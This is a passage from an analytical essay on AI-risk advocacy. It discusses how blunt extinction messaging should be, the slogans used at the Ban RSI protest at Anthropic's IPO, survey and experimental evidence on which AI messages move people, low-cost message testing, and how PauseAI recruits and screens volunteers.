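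The case for moderate wording is mainly that it helps advocates get a hearing. An official who hears about human extinction in the first minute may stop listening, and a legislator who has to draft an amendment this month can't do much with a call for a worldwide halt. Some people who argue for milder rules think those rules are best, so they are hiding nothing. Even someone who would prefer a halt can ask for less without misleading anybody, as long as they state that preference when they propose something Parliament could pass this year. Leahy and Alfour's accusation applies to people who want a halt but don't say so.

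ControlAI, which Alfour now helps lead, similarly combines bluntness about the danger with a cautious request. It briefs people on extinction, then asks them to sign its milder statement.

Campaigners who tell ministers that AI could kill everyone also have less reason to fear sounding extreme, because people in the industry now say the same. The heads of leading AI companies had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction five months before the essay appeared. In 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

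*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much blunter than "AI could kill everyone". Yudkowsky and Soares believe their title, so they are being candid when they use it. Someone who puts the risk at 10 or 20 per cent could not honestly say it, because they think humanity would probably survive. If a group with a range of opinions printed the title on every placard, it would be asking some of its members to overstate their beliefs. Nearly all of them could truthfully say "AI could kill everyone", although it is less forceful.

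A group willing to name extinction still has to decide whether to raise other concerns. Miles preferred one strong argument. He told Elmore that if a campaigner gives three, an opponent can answer the weakest and appear to have won. He was particularly wary of complaints that would have applied equally to the internet. Most new technology has turned out well, so an audience that hears a familiar complaint may assume that fears about AGI are as unfounded as earlier ones. He said he would like a separate group of proud Luddites to exist so that he could argue with them.

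Elmore accepted this point for debate but did not know whether it applied to advocacy. She said there were many reasons to want a pause, from lost jobs to extinction, and that plenty of people outside their circle did not believe technology had always turned out well.

PauseAI tried combining the two in 2026 with "AI is not just coming for your job", its second campaign coordinated across national chapters. Da Rui and Fournes describe worry about employment as an accessible way to start a deeper conversation about catastrophe with people who are not yet concerned about AI safety. They also think much of the public may see preventing extinction as an abstract cause pursued on behalf of future generations, and that movements grow better when members defend their own interests.

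The most detailed accounts cover the French chapter. *Le Monde* reported on the chapter's public survey, and the weekly magazine *Le Nouvel Obs* published an opinion piece by the chapter. Supporters demonstrated in three cities at once and sent decision-makers an estimated 1,000 or more emails. The chapter also brought in six partner organisations and collected over 70 testimonies, which it reused as campaign material.

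These are PauseAI's own figures, from a funding appeal. The campaign was meant to attract people through concern about their jobs and keep them through concern about extinction, but the figures measure activity, not how many people made that shift. The French chapter has more than 100 paying members, and Activoice makes emails quick to send, so a thousand emails could have come from a thousand newly worried workers or from 100 members writing to ten politicians each. The chapter could learn more by asking the 70 people who gave testimonies what worries them most about AI now.

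The slogan is fairly candid, since "not just" signals that something worse is coming. Leahy and Alfour's objection would apply to a campaign that covered only jobs and left extinction for later. ControlAI's objection to spending staff time on job loss still applies. PauseAI also risks being taken for Luddites, which Da Rui and Fournes list among the ways their movement could fail. They give supporters describing themselves in anti-technology terms as an early sign, and a campaign about jobs is a likely place for that to start.

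### Writing for insiders or for strangers

At her 2023 protest outside Meta, Elmore asked the company not to share its model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. She thought the demand was simple, but some people found it too technical, others disliked the activist tone, and someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly claiming that foreign companies could not build models as powerful as Meta's.

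The organisers of the Ban RSI protest had to explain a harder phrase, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban. Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives*, the web page for the rally, stated the demand: "The next generation of AIs must not be put towards AI research." The organisers accepted that AI was already helping to build AI, but wanted this to go no further than the current level. They chose Anthropic because they thought it had invested the most in RSI and pushed its rivals to follow, and because they did not want the talk that day to be all about profit.

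The page's calendar link included a request to bring a sign that said "PAGE 32". This referred to Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares. Page 32 mentions concerns, some from within the company, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is a striking thing to tell investors, but a passer-by who saw only the sign would not have known what it referred to.

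Two days later Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, praised the turnout, energy and focus on one message, but thought the protest was far too friendly to its target. Some signs were predictable, such as "freeze AI now", but others seemed meant for people who already followed the subject. "What did METR see?" refers to an organisation that tests AI models, and "hold swarm help peer ban RSI" would baffle almost everybody else. Another sign, "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", was addressed to Anthropic itself.

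Tadepalli argued that protesters do not normally share jokes with the organisation they are protesting against, or appeal to its conscience. Protesters who carry signs like these treat Anthropic as an ally who needs a scolding. One speaker ended with "shut it down!", to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that "it" meant recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thought a reporter watching this would see a family squabble and wonder why anyone else should find the matter urgent.

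The tone obviously came from the protesters' liking for the people at Anthropic. Tadepalli quotes one protester, Hu, who told the writer Michel Justen that the situation was conflicting "because we actually like these people". Tadepalli had met the same problem while organising a graduate student strike at the University of California in 2022, when most of the students liked their supervisors and feared damaging the relationship. Without softening their message, the organisers explained that the strike was about the university and not about any one professor, and the professors Tadepalli spoke to understood. Anthropic employees who share the protesters' fears should be able to understand the same distinction.

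The organisers do not seem to have answered Tadepalli directly, but Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, had already given a reason for speaking to insiders. Raemon, a LessWrong user who planned to attend, thought that Anthropic's staff felt misjudged by critics who overgeneralised about them. Raemon therefore credits Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, with real convictions before arguing that Anthropic is far too confident of handling RSI safely, and ends by telling employees that they need a very strong reason to keep doing their day jobs when they could be arguing with their leaders or lobbying politicians for a law. A sign reminding Anthropic of an old promise makes sense for that purpose, though staff may pay it little attention. Tadepalli cites an article by Jasmine Sun in *The New York Times*, according to which Amodei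 had urged staff to stop listening to outside activists.

The press coverage that the organisers later collected did not portray the protesters as divided. AFP's *'We don’t want to die': protesters slam Claude creator Anthropic after IPO* (2026) described about a hundred people gathering in the rain to denounce the company's race towards more powerful models. The speaker's correction was poorly timed, but it looks more reasonable if the aim was message discipline, since "shut it down" could have meant the company or all of AI.

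Tadepalli's complaint about obscurity is better supported. In *Photos*, a report for the local news site Mission Local, Malen (2026) wrote that the crowd called for a ban on "AI, Anthropic and 'RSI'", and then had to explain the last term. In that account, one demand had become three, two of which went much further than anything the organisers proposed. According to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO*, the protesters' concerns included a possible AI bubble, and only some protesters called specifically for an end to RSI.

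RSI also has more than one meaning. The organisers use it to mean AI doing the work of building more powerful AI, which has already begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Journalists have mostly used the narrower meaning. In Axios, Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) defined RSI as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance, and KQED defined it similarly. A reader of either article could conclude that the protesters wanted to ban something that does not exist yet. Specialists have not settled the boundary either. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson was still asking how to tell RSI apart from routine AI development.

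Protesters have also made their case without the abbreviation "RSI". At an earlier march past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the organiser Michaël Trazzi told reporters that AI which can automate AI research and improve itself "could be a danger to the human race", according to Futurism. In New York, on the same day as the Ban RSI rally, climate, socialist and community groups stood outside the Nasdaq stock exchange with signs that read "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and "Freeze AI". Hendrix (2026), in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*, heard them chant "This IPO has got to go!" Passers-by could easily understand the chant, but it is less clear what a legislator should do in response.

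*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published for the share sale, uses harsher language. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff. It names no law or treaty, which may be why Nate Soares of MIRI could sign it alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Attacking a company can bring together people who want opposite policies, a problem coalitions also have with shared slogans. But a group can be both harsh and specific. When the Future of Life Institute announced the statement, its chair called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies", and its president asked the company to stop pursuing RSI and push for a law that would bind its competitors.

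By early December the organisers had rewritten their page. Ban RSI's *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7* invites people to California's State Capitol, where the natural audience is legislators. In the opening, the organisers now blame "AI companies" instead of Anthropic alone, and they have dropped the request for "PAGE 32" signs but kept the quotation. The photographs show signs that a stranger could understand, such as "Don't invest in extinction", and a banner reading "BAN AI THAT BUILDS AI". The organisers chose the photographs afterwards, so they are not evidence of what most of the crowd was carrying, but they suggest that Tadepalli described the odder signs.

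The new page also describes the ban, under which large companies could not use any AI more powerful than today's for AI research. One way to enforce this would be to require stronger models to have safeguards that make them refuse such work, even inside the company, and to have testers try to get round those safeguards. People could still use powerful AI for safety research that clearly did not make it more capable. The organisers say this is their favourite proposal but that they would welcome other ways of slowing AI down. They therefore answer Miles's problem by putting a flat demand on the banner and listing the alternatives underneath. There is no sign that Tadepalli's criticism prompted the changes.

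### Checking a slogan

A group can catch many of these problems before it prints anything by using the check below, which takes an afternoon. The check will not show whether a slogan persuades people. Finding that out requires an experiment.

1. **Ask strangers what it means.** Show the slogan to ten people who have never heard of the group, and ask what it demands and from whom. In Britain, many people would take "Ban RSI" for a campaign about repetitive strain injury. To a trader watching Anthropic's shares, RSI is the relative strength index, a measure of price momentum. "Ban AI that builds AI" takes three more words and avoids both.

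2. **List the policies it could support.** Write down the laws that a politician could pass while claiming to have met the demand, starting with the least useful. Under Anthropic's definition, a ban on RSI could allow AI to do nearly all the research as long as a human approved each step. "Pause AI" could mean a pause in one country. Da Rui and Fournes want a treaty, so they watch for opponents quoting PauseAI's materials as proof that the West would stop and China would win. Elmore thought messages about alignment were riskier still, because people who misunderstand them may support the opposite of what the speaker wants. A call for more alignment research, for instance, could become a reason to give AI companies more money.

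3. **Imagine that circumstances change.** "This IPO has got to go" was out of date by the afternoon. Ban RSI's first page said that Anthropic was "making trillions", but the revenue chart further down gave $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so only the company's market value could justify the word. A limit at "today's level" rises with each new model unless the group fixes a date or a score. The December page suggests using the ECI, an index that combines many benchmark results. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out the authors' condition about present methods, so the title would become false if somebody found a reliable way to control superintelligence, even though the book's argument would not.

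## Testing what messages do to an audience

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a short talk, had a longer conversation with the moderator, Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Attendees answered the same questions anonymously before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched 89 people's answers and reported that the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

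Those figures overstate the change. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people moved up one range. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

People who had previously heard only a little about the argument were the most likely to change their answers. Nine of the 15 chose a higher range afterwards, and none chose a lower one. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven chose a higher range and one chose a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts chose a higher range, and two chose a lower one.

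Ten experts are too few to show that the argument only works on people who don't know much about AI. If each expert had the same chance of moving up as the people who had heard a great deal, about 22 per cent, there would still be about a one in 12 chance that none of the ten moved up. Kestin and Soares also call this evidence weak, though they suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments.

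Self-selection limits the survey more seriously. The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they put the risk at 50 per cent before the talk began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent. About half of the roughly 180 attendees are also missing from the results because they skipped at least one of the two surveys. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how a random group of voters would react.

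The event also had no control group. Little else was likely to change attendees' answers during an hour in a lecture hall, so the event probably caused most of the shift, but it is less clear which part of it did. Some attendees may have found the argument convincing, while others may have guessed which answer the speaker hoped for. A comparison audience could have heard a talk about AI that did not mention extinction, then answered the same questions. Soares, who gave the talk, also helped evaluate it, and nobody asked the attendees again a month later.

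### Whether extinction stories distract from present-day harms

Some critics think campaigners should not try to raise these estimates. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers their editorial. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has also called the talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

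*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out critics' argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does now. Their premises are that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies keep public debate on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

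Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the talk caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. They add that some of the money could pay for work on present-day harms. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.)

Another version of the argument is that individuals who start worrying about extinction worry less about biased software or deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Depending on their group, participants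 read five news headlines with opening lines about AI catastrophes, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a less certain 0.12 in the third. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

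One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. They concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and says the distraction claim "simply is not true".

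These experiments don't settle whether warnings about superintelligence distract from more immediate harms. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas critics are worried about years of coverage. The main ratings also let participants express concern about every risk without choosing between them. Institutions do have to choose, because a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for deepfakes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, makes the same distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention as open questions.

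A campaigner can therefore be fairly confident that a leaflet about extinction won't make its readers indifferent to deepfakes. To find out whether campaigns distract institutions, researchers could count committee hearings, grants and news stories on each kind of harm before and after the open letters of 2023.

### Which AI issues move people

A group might still do better by leading with another issue, and the Seismic Foundation thinks so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the foundation as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. In October 2025, its researchers and their partners tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults, with three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

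Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reported that messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by children, with existential risk last. People aged 18 to 24 liked the existential risk message better than most, but even they ranked it fourth out of six. The researchers suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI.

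They advise campaigners to start with concerns about jobs and children, then use the resulting public pressure to push for general laws on safety testing and audits, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that the pressure might instead lead to a superficial measure, such as an age limit for chatbots.

The test shows which messages people prefer, but not how well any of them works. Participants had to choose the most and least compelling messages, even if all 18 would have led them to sign a petition or none would have. There was no control group, and the researchers did not ask anyone to take action. Their focus groups also gave a reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. People cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with political action, because they often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

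In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a test better suited to the question. Its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything. In the preregistered randomised trial, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology founder, environmental harm scored 100 on the Lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

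The founder does not explain how the Lab calculated the index. If the Lab gave the top harm 100 and scaled the others against it, a score of 14 does not mean 14 per cent of readers would act. The petition figure combines all participants, so it does not show whether those who read about extinction signed less often. Still, the result deserves some weight, because extinction came last in two quite different tests, one American and one British.

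Both tests took place before public interest surged in September 2026, and news can change results quickly. The founder notes that anger about child safety rose sharply in the Lab's open-ended responses during the week of a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people were using to make fake nude images. Extinction might have ranked higher if the same trial had been run in October.

The founder also cites two recent events as support for the Lab's result. About 300 people joined the London march in February, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less time than marching. It would be fairer to compare the petition's signers with the 30,000 people who have used ControlAI's tool to write to legislators about extinction, although ControlAI advertises nationally and the petition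 came from one town.

Averages can also mislead a group that needs only a small minority. Suppose a message has no effect on almost everyone but persuades one British adult in a thousand to volunteer. That would bring in more than 50,000 people, far more than any AI-risk group has now, yet a sample the size of Seismic's would contain about one of them. Tests like these are a good guide to what most people will sign, but they don't reliably show which message would recruit the most committed volunteers, so ControlAI could accept every figure here and still campaign only on extinction.

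### Attention, belief, support and action

Campaigners need to separate four outcomes of a message: whether people notice the issue, believe what the group says about it, support the policy it wants, and take any action. They often treat a good result on any one of these as proof that the message works.

Pollsters usually measure attention by asking people what worries them most. In a June 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026). A year earlier, Seismic surveyed five countries and found that AI ranked low among important problems, below war, climate change and unemployment. Attention probably grew between the two polls, but they covered different countries and used different questions, so they can't be used to measure the increase.

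Belief is just as sensitive to wording. In October 2025, Yahoo News and YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Eleven months later, about two-thirds of Americans in another poll saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent might well call that a moderate risk but would not call it likely, so the difference of about 13 points may come from the wording, even though a campaigner could present it as a rise.

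The later poll also came straight after warnings from people in the industry, as did YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Both may have measured public worry at its peak.

People can cite the same survey for opposite claims. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Seismic's five-country survey among polls in which concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 per cent. The founder cites Seismic for a fall from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. A group should find the original question before using either figure.

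People can agree with the 2023 statement that AI extinction risk should be a "global priority" without supporting any particular law. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of the public agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The most common objection, raised by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other priorities mattered more, particularly climate change. In a YouGov poll of American voters in July 2023, 70 per cent agreed with the same statement. Among the Harvard audience, 93 per cent already agreed before Soares spoke, so the event could not have increased support much.

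Action means something people actually do, such as signing, writing, donating or marching. Many surveys measure only what people say they would do, and saying so takes no effort.

American figures from October 2025 show how far these outcomes can diverge:

| Outcome | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo News and YouGov |
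| Support for a policy | 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed | Gallup |
| Stated motive to act | Messages about existential risk came last of six themes | Seismic |

A group would emphasise extinction if it saw only the first row and avoid the subject if it saw only the last. The rows don't contradict each other, because a person can believe that AI will probably destroy humanity, want the government to act, and think that a petition would make no difference. In the Yahoo survey, 85 per cent of the people who had used chatbots also found them at least somewhat helpful.

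The message that works best for one outcome may not work best for another. Transformer reported in early 2026 that Social Change Lab had found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, while environmental harm made people most willing to act. A speaker trying to convince a sceptical audience that AI is dangerous might therefore start with weapons. A volunteer collecting signatures might do better to talk about the environmental harm from a local data centre, provided the petition asks for something that would help.

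### Running a test on a small budget

Campaign groups can test messages on real audiences. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that researchers ran with Extinction Rebellion's British branch. Facebook advertisements for local climate events, some worded as urgent instructions and others as polite invitations, reached more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. In *Tell, don't ask*, Shreedhar (2026), one of the researchers, advises campaigners to tell people to act rather than ask them.

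A smaller group could start with an online survey. If it can't decide whether its next leaflet should lead with extinction or jobs, it could write a short text on each, of similar length and with the same closing demand. The survey software then assigns each participant one text at random. Without random assignment, the group could easily compare audiences instead of messages, for example if volunteers hand out one leaflet to shoppers on Saturday and the other to commuters on Monday. Ordinary Facebook advertising has a similar problem, because the system tends to show each advertisement to the people it predicts will respond.

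The test also needs a control message. Hoes and Gilardi's control group read nothing, so some of the effect they measured may have come from reading anything at all about the dangers of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a better control. It randomly assigned AI experts to read either one of several warnings about technology or a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. The campaign group could likewise give a third of its participants a neutral news story about AI, followed by the same demand.

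After reading, participants should answer the same question as in the slogan check, about what the text demands and from whom. Someone who doesn't know which text each participant read can then sort the answers. If a third of the readers think the group wants to ban all AI, any rise in support is partly support for a policy the group doesn't want. Participants then answer one question on belief and one on the policy. Finally, the survey offers everyone the same real petition, and the group counts signatures.

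Two to four weeks later, the advocacy group should ask the same people the belief and policy questions again, and whether they have done anything about AI since. If many more people drop out of one test group than another, the comparison becomes unreliable, because the people a text annoyed may be the ones who dropped out.

A test needs more participants to detect a smaller difference. If a quarter of the control group signs the petition, the test needs about 330 people per text for a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 35 per cent. Detecting a rise to 30 per cent takes about 1,250 per text. For a change in belief as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found, about 250 per text should be enough if most answers fall within a point of the average.

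Some groups can afford this. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for its message experiments. At that rate, testing three texts with 330 people each would cost roughly $8,000, plus the follow-up. A smaller sample would save money, but it wouldn't reliably show which message works better. In *Effective AI Outreach*, an advocate tested short explainers on 100 people and concluded that influencing how people feel about AI risk was highly tractable. With 50 people per text, the petition test would reliably detect a rise from 25 per cent only if more than half the readers signed. A sample of that size is better for finding confusing sentences.

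Before recruiting participants, the organisers should write down which outcome will decide between the leaflets and what result would change their minds. Otherwise, supporters of the losing leaflet will be able to find some question on which it did better.

The Lab also warned in its proposal that a message that works in a survey may fail on the street. A group can check this by printing a different QR code on each version of a leaflet and shuffling the copies before handing them out. The test needs many leaflets. If one recipient in a hundred scans the code, 2,000 copies of each version will produce about 20 scans per version, and even a result of 30 to 20 could easily be luck.

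## Recruiting supporters and screening them

AI-risk groups need some of the people who scan the QR code on a leaflet to write letters, come to marches and eventually run local groups. They also have to decide how much to find out about these people before trusting them with responsibility. PauseAI lets nearly everyone in and hands out responsibility in stages, so most of its screening happens after people join.

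### How people arrive

A software developer described how he got involved with PauseAI in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's funding appeal. He started worrying about AGI in 2025 after listening to podcasts. In January 2026 he came across a video of a talk from PauseAI's first training conference, which convinced him to do something, and he joined the group's Discord chat server. Volunteers there invited him to online meetups. In February he went to the second conference, in Brussels, where he first met people in person who shared his worry. By March he had quit his job to volunteer full-time.

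The video got him to join, but he gave up his job only after meeting other volunteers. He is one unusually keen recruit, and his account doesn't show how most viewers responded, because people who watched the same talk and did nothing further didn't write comments about it.

Forums and books can also help recruit supporters. One founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher, became interested in AI risk mainly through LessWrong posts and started contacting politicians in early 2025. When *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out that September, PauseAI UK held a launch party for supporters. PauseAI has also advertised for a volunteer to get its chief executive and national directors onto podcasts and video channels.

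University groups are a natural place to look for organisers. PauseAI's German chapter finds some of its local leaders through effective altruism and AI safety communities, many of which meet on campuses. When PauseAI US advertised for local group leaders in April 2025, it also pointed students to its summer volunteering.

Leafleting reaches people who would never search for AI risk, but it is slow. In 2024 PauseAI wanted a local organiser who liked talking to strangers and could hand out flyers for long stretches. At about the same time, it had an outreach team that "acts like recruiters do", mostly by sending unsolicited emails.

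Signing a petition is the easiest way to get involved. It takes a minute, and it may give the group an address it can write to. In 2024 PauseAI gave one team the job of collecting a million signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that requires a response from the European Commission. Twelve chapters ran a smaller campaign around India's AI summit in early 2026 and collected thousands of signatures. But because signing is so easy, a signature is a poor guide to who will turn up in person.

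### What essays, fiction and workshops selected for

Many of the founders came from communities that recruited very differently. From 2006, Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of blog essays, which readers came to call the Sequences, about how people reason badly and how they could do better. Between 2010 and 2015 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. It attracted readers who might never have started with an essay on probability. The Center for Applied Rationality, which opened in 2012, ran multi-day workshops for people who wanted to practise the ideas, and interviewed applicants beforehand.

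Nobody needed to screen the essays' readers, because the length put off most people who weren't seriously interested. Someone who finished several hundred of them understood the argument, shared a vocabulary with other readers and probably liked debating probabilities. The essays were an excellent channel by the standard of Vaughan's fidelity model. But they favoured people with plenty of free time and a taste for technical writing, and LessWrong's surveys have repeatedly found a readership that is mostly young, male and highly educated. A community like that can produce researchers more easily than it can organise large protests. Readers who had learned the same ideas still chose different careers, some in AI safety and others at AI companies.

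Effective altruists argued for years about whether their university groups should look for the most promising students or welcome everyone. Supporters of selection reasoned that a few people do most of the good, for instance by starting an important organisation, so an organiser with ten free hours should spend them on the two students most likely to do something similar. Opponents doubted that anyone could identify those two students when they were 19. They also thought that students notice when a new friend is assessing their potential, and that those who dislike it most may be the independent thinkers a movement needs. Besides, anyone with a salary can donate, which was the movement's original request.

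A group has much less reason to screen people for a march, where one more student counts as much as any other, than for running a chapter or speaking to a journalist. PauseAI US wanted local group leaders who knew about AI governance and could give five to ten unpaid hours a week. It also required people to apply for places at its first national conference on grassroots lobbying, scheduled for April 2026 in Washington.

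### Recruiting through people who know each other

Da Rui and Fournes want trained organisers to do most of PauseAI's recruiting, through a method they call recursive organising. A chapter leader teaches other people to do the work, and the best of them go on to lead groups and teach in turn, as Ella Baker taught organisers in the American civil rights movement. The group can then grow without hiring someone each time. If ten organisers each trained two more every year and nobody left, there would be 30 after one year, 90 after two and 270 after three.

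They also rely on research into why people join movements. By their account, the sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson found in 1980 that movements recruit largely through existing relationships. People are far more likely to join when someone they trust has joined.

Their other main source is Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign in which volunteers, many of them white students from the North, went to Mississippi to register Black voters. The work was dangerous, and McAdam compared the applicants who withdrew with those who went. According to da Rui and Fournes, all the applicants already believed in the cause. Those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before, and these differences mattered more than strength of conviction.

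Conviction may still matter. Everyone in the comparison cared enough to apply, so the study can't show how much caring matters to someone who has never heard of the campaign. Similarly, height may not predict who scores most among professional basketball players, but it still helps people become professionals. The volunteers in Mississippi also risked beatings and murder, whereas most PauseAI volunteers risk very little. Da Rui and Fournes accept that personal ties matter most when joining demands a lot.

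The study fits PauseAI well in one respect. The people who apply to volunteer, about 200 a month according to the funding appeal, have already offered to take part, as McAdam's applicants had. If his finding carries over, introducing them to someone nearby who is going to the next meeting will do more to keep them than another briefing on extinction. A chapter could test this by introducing a random half of its new applicants to a volunteer in the same town, then comparing attendance between the two halves.

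Da Rui and Fournes also draw on the sociologist Damon Centola's distinction between easy actions, which can spread through advertisements and distant acquaintances, and costly or controversial ones, which people usually take only after repeated encouragement from several people they trust, especially if those people also know each other. On this view, an advertisement is a reasonable way to get someone to sign a petition, but a person is more likely to join a protest outside an AI company if a sister, a neighbour and a colleague are all going.

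Friends and colleagues can also keep people away. A later study by McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen, which da Rui and Fournes also cite, found that knowing a member helps when joining fits how someone already sees themselves, perhaps as a worried parent. Colleagues who find the subject embarrassing discourage people from joining, which is one reason PauseAI tries to look mainstream.

In Germany, when a possible leader emerges in a new city, a full-time volunteer plans the first event with locals, then travels there to help them hand out flyers. The new group joins a monthly call, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if the leader leaves. That matters because some early PauseAI groups ended when one or two volunteers got busy or moved away. The conferences train more people at once. About 80 people from 15 countries came to Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some had founded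 a Belgian chapter.

Training can get worse as organisers pass it on. If each passed on 90 per cent of what they had learned, people four steps from the first trainers would receive about two-thirds of the original training. PauseAI tries to limit this loss with written guides, shared training material and mentoring by senior organisers.

Recruiting through friends provides some light screening, since members are unlikely to bring along someone who alarms them. But it also tends to bring in people like the existing members, because software developers mostly know other software developers. If PauseAI relied only on its members' friends, it would probably keep its culture but lose much of its reach. It still needs leaflets and videos for places where it has no members.

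### From an open server to a position of trust

PauseAI's Discord server, which anyone can join, had more than 1,500 members when PauseAI described its teams there. According to its public code page, PauseAI's PauseBot program records each newcomer's username and joining date. If the newcomer has a label for a particular country, the program also emails that country's coordinator. The emails help chapters find new people quickly, but the program doesn't check who they are. At this stage moderators can judge newcomers only by what they write.

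The server also puts some people off. In *Alternative to Discord*, a post on the server, a volunteer proposed using Telegram as well and quoted an activist handbook's warning that people have to download Discord and get used to it. That might deter a retired nurse but not a 20-year-old who already spends his evenings in chat rooms, so PauseAI loses some reach without becoming any safer.

PauseAI's volunteer form asks for a name, email address and country, along with any skills the applicant chooses to mention (PauseAI, 2026). This is enough to contact someone but not to verify who they are. Applicants also confirm that they have read the volunteer agreement. According to PauseAI's *Join the Operations Team*, they then receive a volunteer role on Discord and can give themselves access to the team channels by clicking a button. The confirmation may deter honest people who object to the agreement,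 but it won't stop anyone willing to lie. PauseAI can still point to the agreement if it later has to tell someone that they have broken it.

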